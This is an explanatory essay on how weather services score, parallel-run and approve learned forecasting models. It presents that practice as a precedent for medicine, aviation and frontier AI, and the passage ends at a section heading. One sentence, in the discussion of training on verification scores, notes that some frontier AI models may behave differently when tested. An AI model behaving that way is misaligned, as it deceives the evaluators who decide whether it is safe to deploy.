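# Weather forecasting as a precedent for approving learned systems in medicine, aviation and frontier AI

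## How does a weather model come to be trusted for daily use?

Most countries have a national weather service that issues public forecasts and warns of dangerous weather. Nearly all of this work depends on computer models of the atmosphere, and when a service builds a new model, it has to decide whether the model is good enough to rely on. For about sixty years, these models solved the equations of physics. Since 2025, several services have also approved neural networks trained on records of past weather. These are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. Anyone who has to approve a learned system in another field therefore has reason to ask how the weather services did this.

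### From observations to a warning

Forecasting starts with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that makes global forecasts for its member states, receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, it makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Satellites measure radiation at different wavelengths, from which software infers the temperature and humidity of the air below.

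A model cannot start from these measurements as they stand. It needs a temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid that covers the globe at many heights, and over oceans, deserts and the poles there are few instruments at the surface. So the service combines the observations with a short forecast from the previous run. Meteorologists call this data assimilation, and its product is the analysis: the best estimate of the atmosphere's state at one moment. For a single thermometer the arithmetic is simple. If the short forecast gives $x_b$ and the thermometer reads $y$, the analysis is

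$$x_a = x_b + k\,(y - x_b), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical errors of the forecast and the thermometer. A forecast of 10 °C and a reading of 12 °C, if equally reliable, give 11 °C, and a better thermometer moves the answer towards 12. Real systems solve a far larger version of this problem for millions of quantities at once. They also use the physical links between quantities, so that a pressure reading in one place can correct the wind nearby.

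A model run starts from the analysis and simulates the atmosphere over the coming hours and days. Small errors in the starting state grow, so services also run the model many times from slightly different starting states. These runs form an ensemble, and forecasters are more confident where the runs agree.

A weather model's output, which meteorologists call guidance, goes to human forecasters, who decide how to use it. At the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, forecasters compare several models, including those of other countries' services, and check them against live observations. For instance, if the day is cloudier than expected, the ground may stay cooler and fog may form overnight, and the forecaster can adjust the forecast. Some forecasters also brief local authorities and emergency responders when severe weather is on the way. The forecasters issue the official forecast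 or warning, which can differ from the output of all the models.

### Physics-based and learned models

A physics-based model computes the future atmosphere by solving the equations of air motion, heat and moisture. The Norwegian Vilhelm Bjerknes set out the approach in 1904, the first computer forecast followed in 1950, and weather services began to use such models in the 1960s, as Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) recount in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and advances them all in short time steps. It can only approximate anything much smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, with simplified formulas. Smaller boxes help, but halving their width takes roughly eight times the computing power. Progress has been slow and steady, at about one day of forecast accuracy per decade between 1985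 and 2020, according to the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) in *Cool's Moving Out and Moving In*.

A learned weather model does not solve these equations. It is a neural network with many millions of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the network, given the weather at two moments in the past, returns the weather at the next. ECMWF's version, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), works in steps of six hours:

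$$\hat{x}_{t+6\text{h}} = F_\theta(x_{t-6\text{h}},\, x_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the atmosphere and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers, chosen in training to make the average squared error small. Feeding each output back in as the next input forty times gives a ten-day forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, after about three days of training on a supercomputer. But a plain network's forecasts are not guaranteed to be physically possible. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and in places it predicted more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. ECMWF removed both faults by building limits into the network's last layer.

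Learned weather models usually train on a reanalysis, a consistent set of analyses that a weather service produces by running one fixed system over decades of stored observations. The service's everyday analyses are less suitable because the service keeps improving the system that makes them, so a jump in the numbers may reflect new software rather than a change in the weather. Most learned models use ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, whose grid points are about 31 km apart. AIFS trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, and then more briefly on ECMWF's operational analyses, which it receives as input in daily use.

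A learned weather model still depends on physics-based models, both in training and each time it makes a forecast. It trains on a reanalysis, in which a physics-based model has filled the gaps between observations, and it picks up the physical relationships that the gap-filling left in the data. *Learning from nature* (2025) makes this point about data-driven models in general. A network trained on complete, gridded states of the atmosphere also needs one to start each forecast from, and this usually comes from a physics-based assimilation system. An ECMWF presentation describes the operational AIFS as having a "hard dependency" on that system. The same slides include George Craig's estimate, from a 2025 workshop, that a better model might extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and a better starting state by four or five.

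Researchers are trying to forecast without the analysis, the starting state that a physics-based system supplies to learned models. Aardvark Weather, the subject of *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, is a single learned model that replaces the whole forecasting pipeline. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts from only the latest 30 hours of observations. Because it runs in real time, it has to handle gaps, delays and bad readings that researchers could remove from a historical dataset beforehand. Shipway and colleagues argue that a system relying only on observations would also be more vulnerable to interruptions or recalibrations of the instruments. Until such systems mature, a service that approves a learned model will still need the physics-based system that produces the analysis.

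### Qualification and its three parts

Qualification is the decision, based on stated evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. The use matters because a model may be good enough to run alongside the existing one as a second opinion but not to replace it, or may forecast tomorrow's temperature reliably but typhoons poorly.

To gather evidence on a candidate model, weather services score its forecasts against observations, run it in real time beside the current model, and have forecasters work with it. Germany's national service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), did all three with its learned global model, AICON. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe the process in a paper also titled *AICON*.

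A weather service scores a new model's forecasts to check how accurate they are, and in particular whether they are at least as accurate as the ones it already has. Meteorologists call this systematic comparison of forecasts with what happened verification. DWD compared a year of AICON forecasts with those of ICON, its physics-based model, using weather stations and balloon soundings as the reference. Both models started from the same analysis, so neither had better starting data. AICON was more accurate for most quantities near the ground in the first days, above all in summer. It was less accurate for surface pressure beyond about the second day, and in winter it was clearly worse at predicting the height of the pressure levels in the upper air, which forecasters use to follow large weather systems.

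About half of that year consisted of re-forecasts, which DWD ran afterwards on stored data. Re-forecasts are good evidence of accuracy, but they do not show whether the model can deliver forecasts on time every day from whatever data have arrived. A parallel run is meant to test this by running the candidate in real time beside the operational model before the candidate replaces or joins it. AICON went into round-the-clock technical operation on 2 September 2025, and DWD declared it operational six months later, on 2 March 2026. ECMWF had run AIFS in a pre-operational test for some sixteen months before its launch in February 2025. Much of the work in this phase was ordinary engineering, such as backups, monitoring, written procedures for the operators and a sealed software package that behaves the same on every machine. Unlike classical models, AICON does not always produce output identical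 to the last bit when it runs again on identical input, because DWD judged that the benefit did not justify the extra computing.

A model can pass both of these tests and still be of little help to a forecaster who has to issue a warning, so forecasters review it too. From September 2025, DWD's forecasters compared AICON almost daily with ICON and other models. They found it useful in practice and very similar to ICON in quality for rain, temperature, wind and pressure. They also noticed that it tended to underestimate strong winds and was better at forecasting rain along weather fronts than convective showers. The review was partly meant to give them time to learn how the model behaves before they had to rely on it. This is the least rigorous of the evidence, because the forecasters used no quantitative measures. Göcke and colleagues give only a short summary of the forecasters' impressions,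 so an outsider cannot check how well founded the verdict was.

Different kinds of evidence catch different faults. AICON produces implausibly heavy rain at isolated grid points along coastlines, but this becomes visible only about 72 hours into a forecast. DWD's forecasters were unlikely to notice it because they mainly looked at the first three days, and at Germany and Central Europe. A comparison with satellite rainfall estimates shows it clearly. AICON also made Typhoon Sinlaku, a category 5 storm of April 2026, too weak. ICON made the same error to a lesser degree, although AICON forecast the storm's path better in the storm's early days. DWD runs AICON operationally while it works on these faults. This is easier to defend because AICON runs alongside ICON, so forecasters can still consult both.

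Meteorologists do not consider the procedure settled for learned models. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, reports in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) that more than 200 experts met in October 2025 to improve how services evaluate such models before operational use. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, point out that evaluations so far cover a few years at best, which is short for a system as variable as the atmosphere. They acknowledge that the same caution applies to physics-based models, and they think it unclear how far verification methods developed alongside those older models need to change.

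*Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) warns that as testing gets easier and developers rely on it more, they may end up with models that do well on everything in the tests. Users may then also trust parts that nobody tested. The paper applies this warning to both physics-based and learned models. The risk is probably worse for learned models, because a physics-based model at least applies the same equations in the untested cases, whereas only more testing can establish that a network behaves well there.

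### Why other fields look to the weather services

Despite these reservations, weather services now use learned models in public-safety work. DWD bases its official warnings partly on AICON's forecasts, and NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, has launched a suite of learned global models to guide its forecasters. The services already had decades of scored forecasts, a strong physics-based model to compare with on the same days, and staff whose job included deciding which model to believe. "Better than what we have now" therefore had a definite meaning before the first learned model arrived. Recht, who teaches weather as the first modern case study in a graduate seminar on forecasting, counts it among the field's greatest successes.

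The question for medicine, aviation and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them) is which parts of weather forecasting practice transfer. Some probably will not, because a weather forecast can be checked within hours or days and does not change the weather it predicts. When a hospital's software predicts that a patient will deteriorate, doctors step in. If the patient then stays well, the doctors cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

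## How are forecasts scored, and what can a good score hide?

To compare two weather models over a year, a weather service has to reduce millions of differences between forecasts and outcomes to a few scores. Each score measures a particular kind of error, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The choice of score matters more for learned models, because developers often train them to do well on the same scores that others later use to judge them.

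### The standard scores

For a forecast of a single value, such as a temperature, the most common score is the root mean square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ the observation. The reference page on verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, works through ten daily temperature forecasts with an RMSE of 3.2 °C. The average size of the errors is only 2.8 °C. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight: a single miss of 6 °C contributes 36 of the 100 squared degrees in the total. This is useful if large errors are especially costly, but it can also encourage cautious forecasts.

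An RMSE of 3.2 °C means little by itself, because temperature is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others. Meteorologists therefore compare the score $S$ with the score $S_{\text{ref}}$ of a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast only as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0. The baseline is often the long-term average for the date, or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. In the ten-day example, the long-term average is 14 °C. Forecasting 14 °C every day would give a mean squared error of 50.8, compared with 10 for the real forecasts, so their skill is $1 - 10/50.8 = 0.80$. A service deciding whether to replace a model would use the current model as the baseline.

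Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score is the mean squared error of such forecasts:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

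The forecaster stated probability $p_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, the event followed on a fraction $\bar{o}_k$ of them, and $\bar{o}$ is the event's overall frequency. Reliability is the meteorologists' word for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and this term is zero when the two match. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. Suppose that it rains on 50 days out of 100, and three forecasters do the following:

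| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on 50 days (rain on 40), 20% on the rest (rain on 10) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% on those same days | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. The one who always says 100% or 0% is overconfident but separates wet days from dry ones as well as the best of the three. Anyone with the past record could correct the overconfidence by reading "100%" as 80%. Missing resolution can't be corrected this way, because a forecast of 50% every day contains no information about which days will be wet.

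The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this idea to quantities such as temperature, where the forecast assigns probabilities to a range of values. For an ensemble, it is the average distance between the runs and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two runs picked at random with replacement. If two runs give 10 °C and 14 °C and the outcome is 12 °C, the CRPS is $2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 = 1$ °C. A single forecast of 10 °C would score 2 °C, the size of its error.

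### Honest forecasts and useful ones

The Brier score and the CRPS are both proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best score on average by issuing the forecast they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70%. Stating a probability $p$ gives an expected Brier score of $0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = 0.7$. If the score were instead the absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome, its expected value would be $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p$. This falls as $p$ rises, so the forecaster would score best by announcing a 100% chance of rain.

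Propriety matters even if nobody is tempted to exaggerate. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* shows that only proper scores give an internally consistent evaluation of probability forecasts. Under an improper score, a model that gives the true probabilities can score worse than one that does not. The problem is more direct for a learned model, because training adjusts the network towards whatever output scores best.

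A proper score covers only part of what makes a forecast good. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three kinds of goodness. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, quality is the match between forecasts and observations, and value is the benefit people gain by using the forecast to make decisions. The scores above measure quality. Consistency is hard for outsiders to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme to examine a set of forecasts and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

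A forecast's quality does not determine its value to users. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right, but almost nobody needs it. If a model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts each one a few kilometres from where it forms, the forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, even though a forecaster could use it to warn the whole region. CAWCR gives both examples, and the thunderstorm example matters more for learned models.

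### What happens when a model trains on the score

Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring grid cells, A or B, with equal probability, and the other cell will stay dry. A model that puts all the rain in A is exactly right half the time. The other half of the time it is wrong by 10 mm in both cells, for a total squared error of $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$, so its expected squared error is 100. A model that forecasts 5 mm in each cell is always wrong by 5 mm in both, for a total squared error of $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. This blurred forecast has half the expected squared error of the sharp one, even though it never rains in both cells.

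Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced shower counts as an error where the rain fell and again where the model predicted it. The blurred forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, and the average always minimises expected squared error. But if drains overflow at 8 mm, one of the two cells will flood, and the blurred forecast doesn't show this.

For physics-based models, the double penalty is mainly a nuisance when someone scores them. It does not make their storms any weaker, because the equations still produce a sharp storm somewhere. Training a network on squared error builds the blurring into the model. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show why with a short calculation. Let the true quantity vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1, let the forecast vary with a standard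 deviation of $\sigma$, and let the correlation between them be $\rho$. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma$$

which is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. If $\rho = 0.6$, a forecast that varies as much as the real weather has an error of 0.80. Shrinking its variations to 0.6 of their realistic size cuts the error to 0.64, a gain of 20% with no new information about the weather.

Small features are generally harder to predict than large ones, especially further ahead, so training smooths them the most. Subich and colleagues measured this effect in GraphCast, a learned global model from Google DeepMind. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, but its five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the energy in features with a wavelength of about 1,250 km. The model could still predict a hurricane's position well, because large-scale winds steer the storm, but it made the storm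 too weak.

An early comparison with station data shows how misleading RMSE can be for rain. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Ramavajjala and Mitra, 2023) tested a version of the learned model FourCastNet on North American rainfall in 2020. Its RMSE was much lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based model, and lower even than that of ERA5, the reanalysis it had trained on. But a dummy forecast of no rain anywhere, at any time, had a still lower RMSE. The network probably scored well because it predicted too little rain.

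Training an ensemble on the CRPS avoids much of this. If one run puts the 10 mm in cell A and another puts it in cell B, the CRPS totals 5 mm over the two cells. The sharp and blurred single forecasts each have an expected score of 10 mm, which is worse than the score of the ensemble that includes both possible locations. Bröcker and colleagues note that recent learned ensembles produce runs with very little smoothing.

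However, when the CRPS scores each cell separately, it cannot detect impossible combinations of rain across cells. An ensemble with one run wet in both cells and one run dry in both would also score 5 mm, although neither outcome is possible. Scores calculated over many points together can in principle tell these ensembles apart. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) compares three models that differ only in the proper score used for training. One was trained with the CRPS, and the other two were each trained with a different related score of this broader kind. The models had similar skill outside the tropics, but in the tropics one of the two trained with broader scores did best and the other did worst. This is some evidence that the choice among proper scores is not critical. But the comparison used maps with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about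 165 km at the equator, so it could easily have missed differences in fine detail.

### Does a good score still mean the same thing?

This problem was central to the WMO workshop in October 2025. Verification used to measure how good a forecast was after it had been made. WMO reports that many developers now train their models on verification scores, so the choice of score shapes how the model behaves. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts with too much rain. A model that blurs its forecasts does so both under test and in daily use, but the score fails to show it. Some frontier AI models, by contrast, may behave differently when they are tested.

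Training on the score also complicates comparisons between learned and physics-based models, since developers cannot optimise a physics-based model for RMSE in the same way. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes and several forecasts that contain exactly the same information but score differently. One forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, and another is a high value that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. The average has the better RMSE, 7.58 against 12.46 (lower is better). On a score designed for high values, the high value does better, with 1.43 against 2.58.

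Their remedy is to convert each model's output into probabilities by the same statistical procedure and then compare CRPS. All the simulated forecasts then score 3.52. On real forecasts, GraphCast still outperforms ECMWF's leading physics-based model by this measure, so its advantage is not just a by-product of training on squared error. The drawback is that the procedure corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring. The score therefore measures how informative the output could be after correction, but a forecaster may have to work with the raw output.

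The choice of score can also change the ranking of learned models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways. For wind speed more than a week ahead, GraphCast had the lowest mean squared error, but Microsoft's Aurora had the best corrected CRPS. The rankings changed far more for record-breaking weather.

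Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether it is circular to train and judge a model on the same score, or whether judging it on a different one would put it at an unfair disadvantage. The answer probably depends on the use. If a user's losses grow with the square of the error, that user needs a model trained on squared error. Someone deciding whether to issue a flood warning faces a different pattern of losses, so the same model may not suit them.

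### Checks beyond the score

Since no single score is enough, meteorologists have proposed other checks. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) organises them with a scheme modelled on Murphy's. A forecast can be realistic because it is close to the observations on a given day, because it has the same statistical character as the observations on average, or because it is compatible with the laws of physics. Ordinary scores measure only the first of these. For single forecasts, improving the statistical character can even make the score worse. In the calculation above, restoring the full variation would raise the error from 0.64 to 0.80.

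A power spectrum is the usual check on statistical character. It shows how much variation a forecast contains at each spatial scale, so blurring appears as too little variation at small scales. A simpler measure, called forecast activity, gives the overall amount of variation as one number. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) reviews the papers behind eight leading learned models from 2022 to 2024. All of them reported RMSE, but only two reported activity. A good spectrum is not sufficient, because random noise with the right strength at each scale would also pass.

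Spatial methods deal with the double penalty by not requiring an exact match. The fractions skill score, for example, compares the share of cells with heavy rain in the forecast and in the observations, within windows of increasing size. If a window covers both A and B, and a cell counts as wet when it gets at least 8 mm, half the cells are wet in reality. The sharp forecast also has half its cells wet, even if the rain is in the wrong cell, while the blurred forecast has none. Other methods treat each area of rain as an object and measure the error in its position separately from the errors in its amount and shape. Bröcker and colleagues suggest trying neighbourhood methods of this kind on learned models.

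Checking for physical realism means looking for forecasts that could not happen, such as the negative rainfall in an early version of AIFS. If a physics-based model breaks a balance that its designers built in, they know the design or code has a mistake. For learned models, Bröcker and colleagues call physical realism "at best an acquired trait". Ben-Bouallègue adds that networks can produce statistically plausible features that an expert would recognise as obvious mistakes. Scores usually miss these mistakes, and people find them by looking at individual forecasts. There is no agreed numerical measure of physical realism, so a weather service cannot yet set a pass mark for it.

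A forecast's score also depends on the reference used as ground truth. Services often use an analysis, which is partly produced by a model, so a forecast can score well by sharing that model's errors. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on learned data assimilation, gives the extreme case of a system that would get a perfect CRPS because its forecast and its own analysis were both just the long-term average. In the paper's tests, changing only the reference shifted an ensemble's apparent skill by nearly a day of forecast time.

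*Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar effect for two-day temperature forecasts scored against ECMWF's operational analyses. Three learned ensembles that use ERA5 had a CRPS 43% to 61% higher (worse) than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A fourth learned ensemble, which its developers fine-tuned on the operational analyses and which starts from them, had a CRPS 31% lower than the physics-based ensemble. The models also differ in other ways, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap.

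Scoring against weather stations and balloons, as DWD did for AICON, avoids most of this problem. When Ramavajjala and Mitra did so, FourCastNet, ECMWF's physics-based model and ERA5 had nearly the same errors for most quantities other than rain, and the advantage learned models had shown against reanalysis largely disappeared. That result is from 2023 and concerns an early model, so it can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Station measurements also contain errors, and stations are dense in Europe and North America but sparse across much of the global South. A model could therefore forecast poorly over a large part of the world with little effect on its average score.

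Finally, the test should not include data that the developers used in training. This is easy to get wrong when a model goes through several rounds of training on different years. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), for instance, starts its test of GraphCast in 2022 because the operational version had trained on data up to the end of 2021. Even with separate years, if all developers compete on one standard test set, they can gradually fit their models to it, and Bröcker and colleagues say it is unclear how to keep comparisons fair without encouraging this. They also want tests on criteria where learned models do badly, since anyone offering a forecast has an incentive to report the scores that make it look best. Such criteria are hard to identify in advance. A skilled person usually finds problems such as rain over deserts by looking at the maps.

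### NOAA changes what its model trains on

A service that finds blurring can also change the loss function, the score used in training. NOAA did this with its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), a learned model built on GraphCast. The change took effect with version 1.1 on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service notice *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). A NOAA change log lists a similar change under version 1.0, but the notice explicitly states that version 1.1 replaced the mean squared error at each grid point.

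The new loss function uses spherical harmonics, which break a global map into waves of different lengths, so that training can treat large and small features separately. Subich and colleagues had published a loss function of this type for GraphCast in 2025. For each wavelength, let $a$ be the amplitude in the forecast, $b$ the amplitude in reality, and $c$ a measure of how well the two patterns match, with 1 for a perfect match. The ordinary squared error is

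$$(a-b)^2 + 2ab\,(1-c)$$

A network can reduce the second term by shrinking $a$, without matching the pattern any better. Subich and colleagues replaced $ab$ with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$:

$$(a-b)^2 + 2\max(a^2, b^2)\,(1-c)$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, blurring the forecast by shrinking $a$ from 1 to 0.6 now raises the error from 0.80 to 0.96. They retrained GraphCast briefly with this loss function and tested it on 2022, a year outside its training data. The retrained model produced tropical cyclones about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, and its errors in the storms' positions did not change. They estimated that its effective resolution, the smallest scale at which it behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the old model had too little energy at small scales and the new one had slightly too much.

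The AIGFS upgrade also changed the loss function to use wind speed and direction instead of the wind's east–west and north–south components. This may reduce blurring too, because if a strong wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, its components average to no wind at all. NOAA also trained the model further on four years of its own analyses and on forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. The National Weather Service reports that these changes together improve cyclone intensity and rainfall forecasts and reduce "the so-called blurring issue" at longer range. Its notice gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the loss function from that of the extra training. The experiment by Subich and colleagues is better evidence of the loss function's effect, because they retrained GraphCast on the same ECMWF data that its developers had used for its last round of training.

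## What does running a new model beside the old one show?

A weather service can calculate most of these scores from past weather, but it still runs a new model beside the old one for weeks or months before switching. This parallel run is usually too short to show which model is more accurate. It is more useful for testing everything around the model, from the incoming observations to the software of the people who use the forecasts.

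### ECMWF's upgrade procedure

*The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) describes how ECMWF upgrades its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), once or twice a year. Each upgrade takes nine to twelve months. Researchers first test their changes one at a time in a low-resolution version of the model, which uses about 7% as much computing power per forecast as the operational version. They then merge roughly 100 changes, first into ten or fewer groups and later into one new version, checking at each step that changes that worked separately also work together. Usually, only the merged version runs at full resolution. This saves a lot of computing, but a fault that appears only at full resolution is found late, when its cause is hard to trace.

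The last stage is a full experimental suite, a complete copy of the forecasting system that uses the new version. It runs in parallel with the operational system for at least four weeks, or about three months if the upgrade changes the resolution. At first, staff can still correct faults, and users receive only part of the output. ECMWF then allows no further change that would alter a forecast, and gives users the full output so they can look for problems in their own software.

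ECMWF summarises the results in a scorecard, a grid of coloured cells showing where the new version is better or worse than the old one for each quantity, region and forecast length. It chose not to combine these into one score because a single index could skew priorities and hide what had changed. It accepts that some scores will get worse, because "development would stagnate" if every one had to improve. An upgrade can qualify by making forecasts more accurate, making the simulated Earth more realistic, or adding useful products. ECMWF's Research Department builds the new version and decides what passes the early stages. The Forecast Department makes the final decision, typically after at least two seasons of results.

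With hundreds of scores and no fixed weights, the decision leaves a lot to judgement, and ECMWF could probably find grounds for accepting most upgrades. Having a different department make the final decision gives some protection against this, as does publishing the scorecards, which lets users see what got worse.

ECMWF's most recent upgrade followed much the same pattern, but this time it included the learned models. On 12 May 2026, it upgraded the IFS, the single-forecast version of AIFS and the learned ensemble, AIFS ENS. It told users to rely only on test data from 14 April onwards, which gave them four weeks before the upgrade. The systems had to be upgraded together because the old AIFS ENS made worse forecasts when it started from the new IFS's analyses. ECMWF therefore trained the new AIFS ENS partly on experimental analyses from the upgraded IFS.

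A learned model can get worse without anyone changing it if someone changes the system that supplies its input. A decision that the model is good enough therefore applies to both, and a service has to revisit the decision when either changes.

### What tests on past data miss

Observations in an archive can be more complete than the ones a model receives on the day. NCEP Central Operations, which runs NOAA's weather models, posts a message from its duty meteorologist about the data available for each run. On the morning of 24 April 2026, sixteen balloon stations had no report. A report from a seventeenth, in Salem, Oregon, was missing from NAM, a regional model, but had reached the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's main physics-based global model. It presumably arrived after NAM's deadline but before the GFS's. Researchers who later test a model on that day's archive may give it data that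 would have arrived too late for a live forecast.

Users' software can fail too. With version 2 of AIFS, ECMWF changed part of some file names from upper to lower case. A program that looks for the exact old name won't find the new forecast. Four weeks of test files give users a chance to notice such problems. But ECMWF warned that the test files would arrive later than the operational schedule, so users could not use them to check whether they would get the operational forecasts on time.

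People may also object to losing a product they rely on, and accuracy scores can't show who relies on it. In June 2025, the National Weather Service gave users a month to comment on a plan to retire several regional models and listed the products that would disappear (*Public Information Statement 25-41*, 2025).

Finally, a parallel run tests the model on weather that had not happened when its developers built it. This is especially valuable for learned models, because training uses up much of the past weather that could otherwise test them. The tests themselves take little computing time. At two and a half minutes per ten-day forecast, AIFS could produce a year of twice-daily forecasts in about 30 hours on one graphics processor. But ECMWF trained AIFS ENS version 2 on data up to 2024, so when the test phase began in April 2026, there was little more than a year of unseen past weather to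 test it on. NOAA (2019) could test version 15 of the GFS, a physics-based model, on three full years, from May 2015 to May 2018. Developers also adjust physics-based models to past weather, but those models have far fewer numbers to adjust.

The comparison is also fair because neither forecast affects the weather. Medicine's closest equivalent is the silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the model's predictions.

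### How small a difference can it detect?

A parallel run is much less useful for measuring small differences in accuracy. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the single-forecast version of AIFS compares version 2 with its predecessor on 180 pairs of forecasts, two a day from 1 January to 31 March 2026. Pairing helps because both models do badly on days when the weather is hard to predict, so the difference between their errors varies less than the errors themselves. But the pairs are not independent, because a model that mishandles a storm in the morning forecast will probably mishandle it again in the evening.

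As an illustration, suppose that the correlation between one difference and the next is $r = 0.5$, and that it halves again with each further step. The 180 pairs then contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r} = 180 \times \frac{0.5}{1.5} = 60$$

independent ones. Suppose also that the differences have a standard deviation of 5% of the typical error. The average difference then has a standard error of $5\%/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.65\%$. By the usual 95% standard, the service can tell it apart from zero only if it is larger than

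$$1.96 \times 0.65\% \approx 1.3\%$$

If the service treated all 180 pairs as independent, it would put this threshold at 0.7% and would too often mistake luck for progress. With the threshold at 1.3%, the test would detect a true difference of exactly that size only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about 1.8% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The correlation and the 5% standard deviation are assumptions, but ECMWF's experience is similar. Buizza and colleagues report that detecting a typical small change of 0.5% in medium-range scores can take up to six months. (In the calculation above, six months would be enough if the standard deviation were 2.8% instead of 5%.) Under the original assumptions, a four-week parallel run has 56 pairs and a threshold of 2.3%. It could reveal a serious deterioration, but it could not show that a typical upgrade is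 an improvement. That evidence has to come from longer experiments, mostly on past weather.

The scorecard can also show differences that aren't real, because it makes so many comparisons. It has thousands of cells, covering more than thirty quantities, up to eleven regions and ten forecast lengths. If the two versions were equally good, about one cell in twenty would still pass a 95% test by chance. ECMWF therefore puts a frame only around results that pass at 99.7%, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. Neighbouring cells also tend to be right or wrong together, so a chance result can spread across several cells and look like a real pattern.

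Running more forecasts would not remove every limit of the comparison. A few months contain few tropical cyclones, so ECMWF also reruns a new version on past cases. In one ensemble upgrade, allowing for errors in balloon measurements changed the size of the difference between the versions and, in some cases, which one looked better. The AIFS scorecard compares the new model, starting from the new IFS's analyses, with the old model, starting from the old IFS's analyses. This is what users need to know about the joint upgrade, but it doesn't show how much the network itself improved.

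### Three launches

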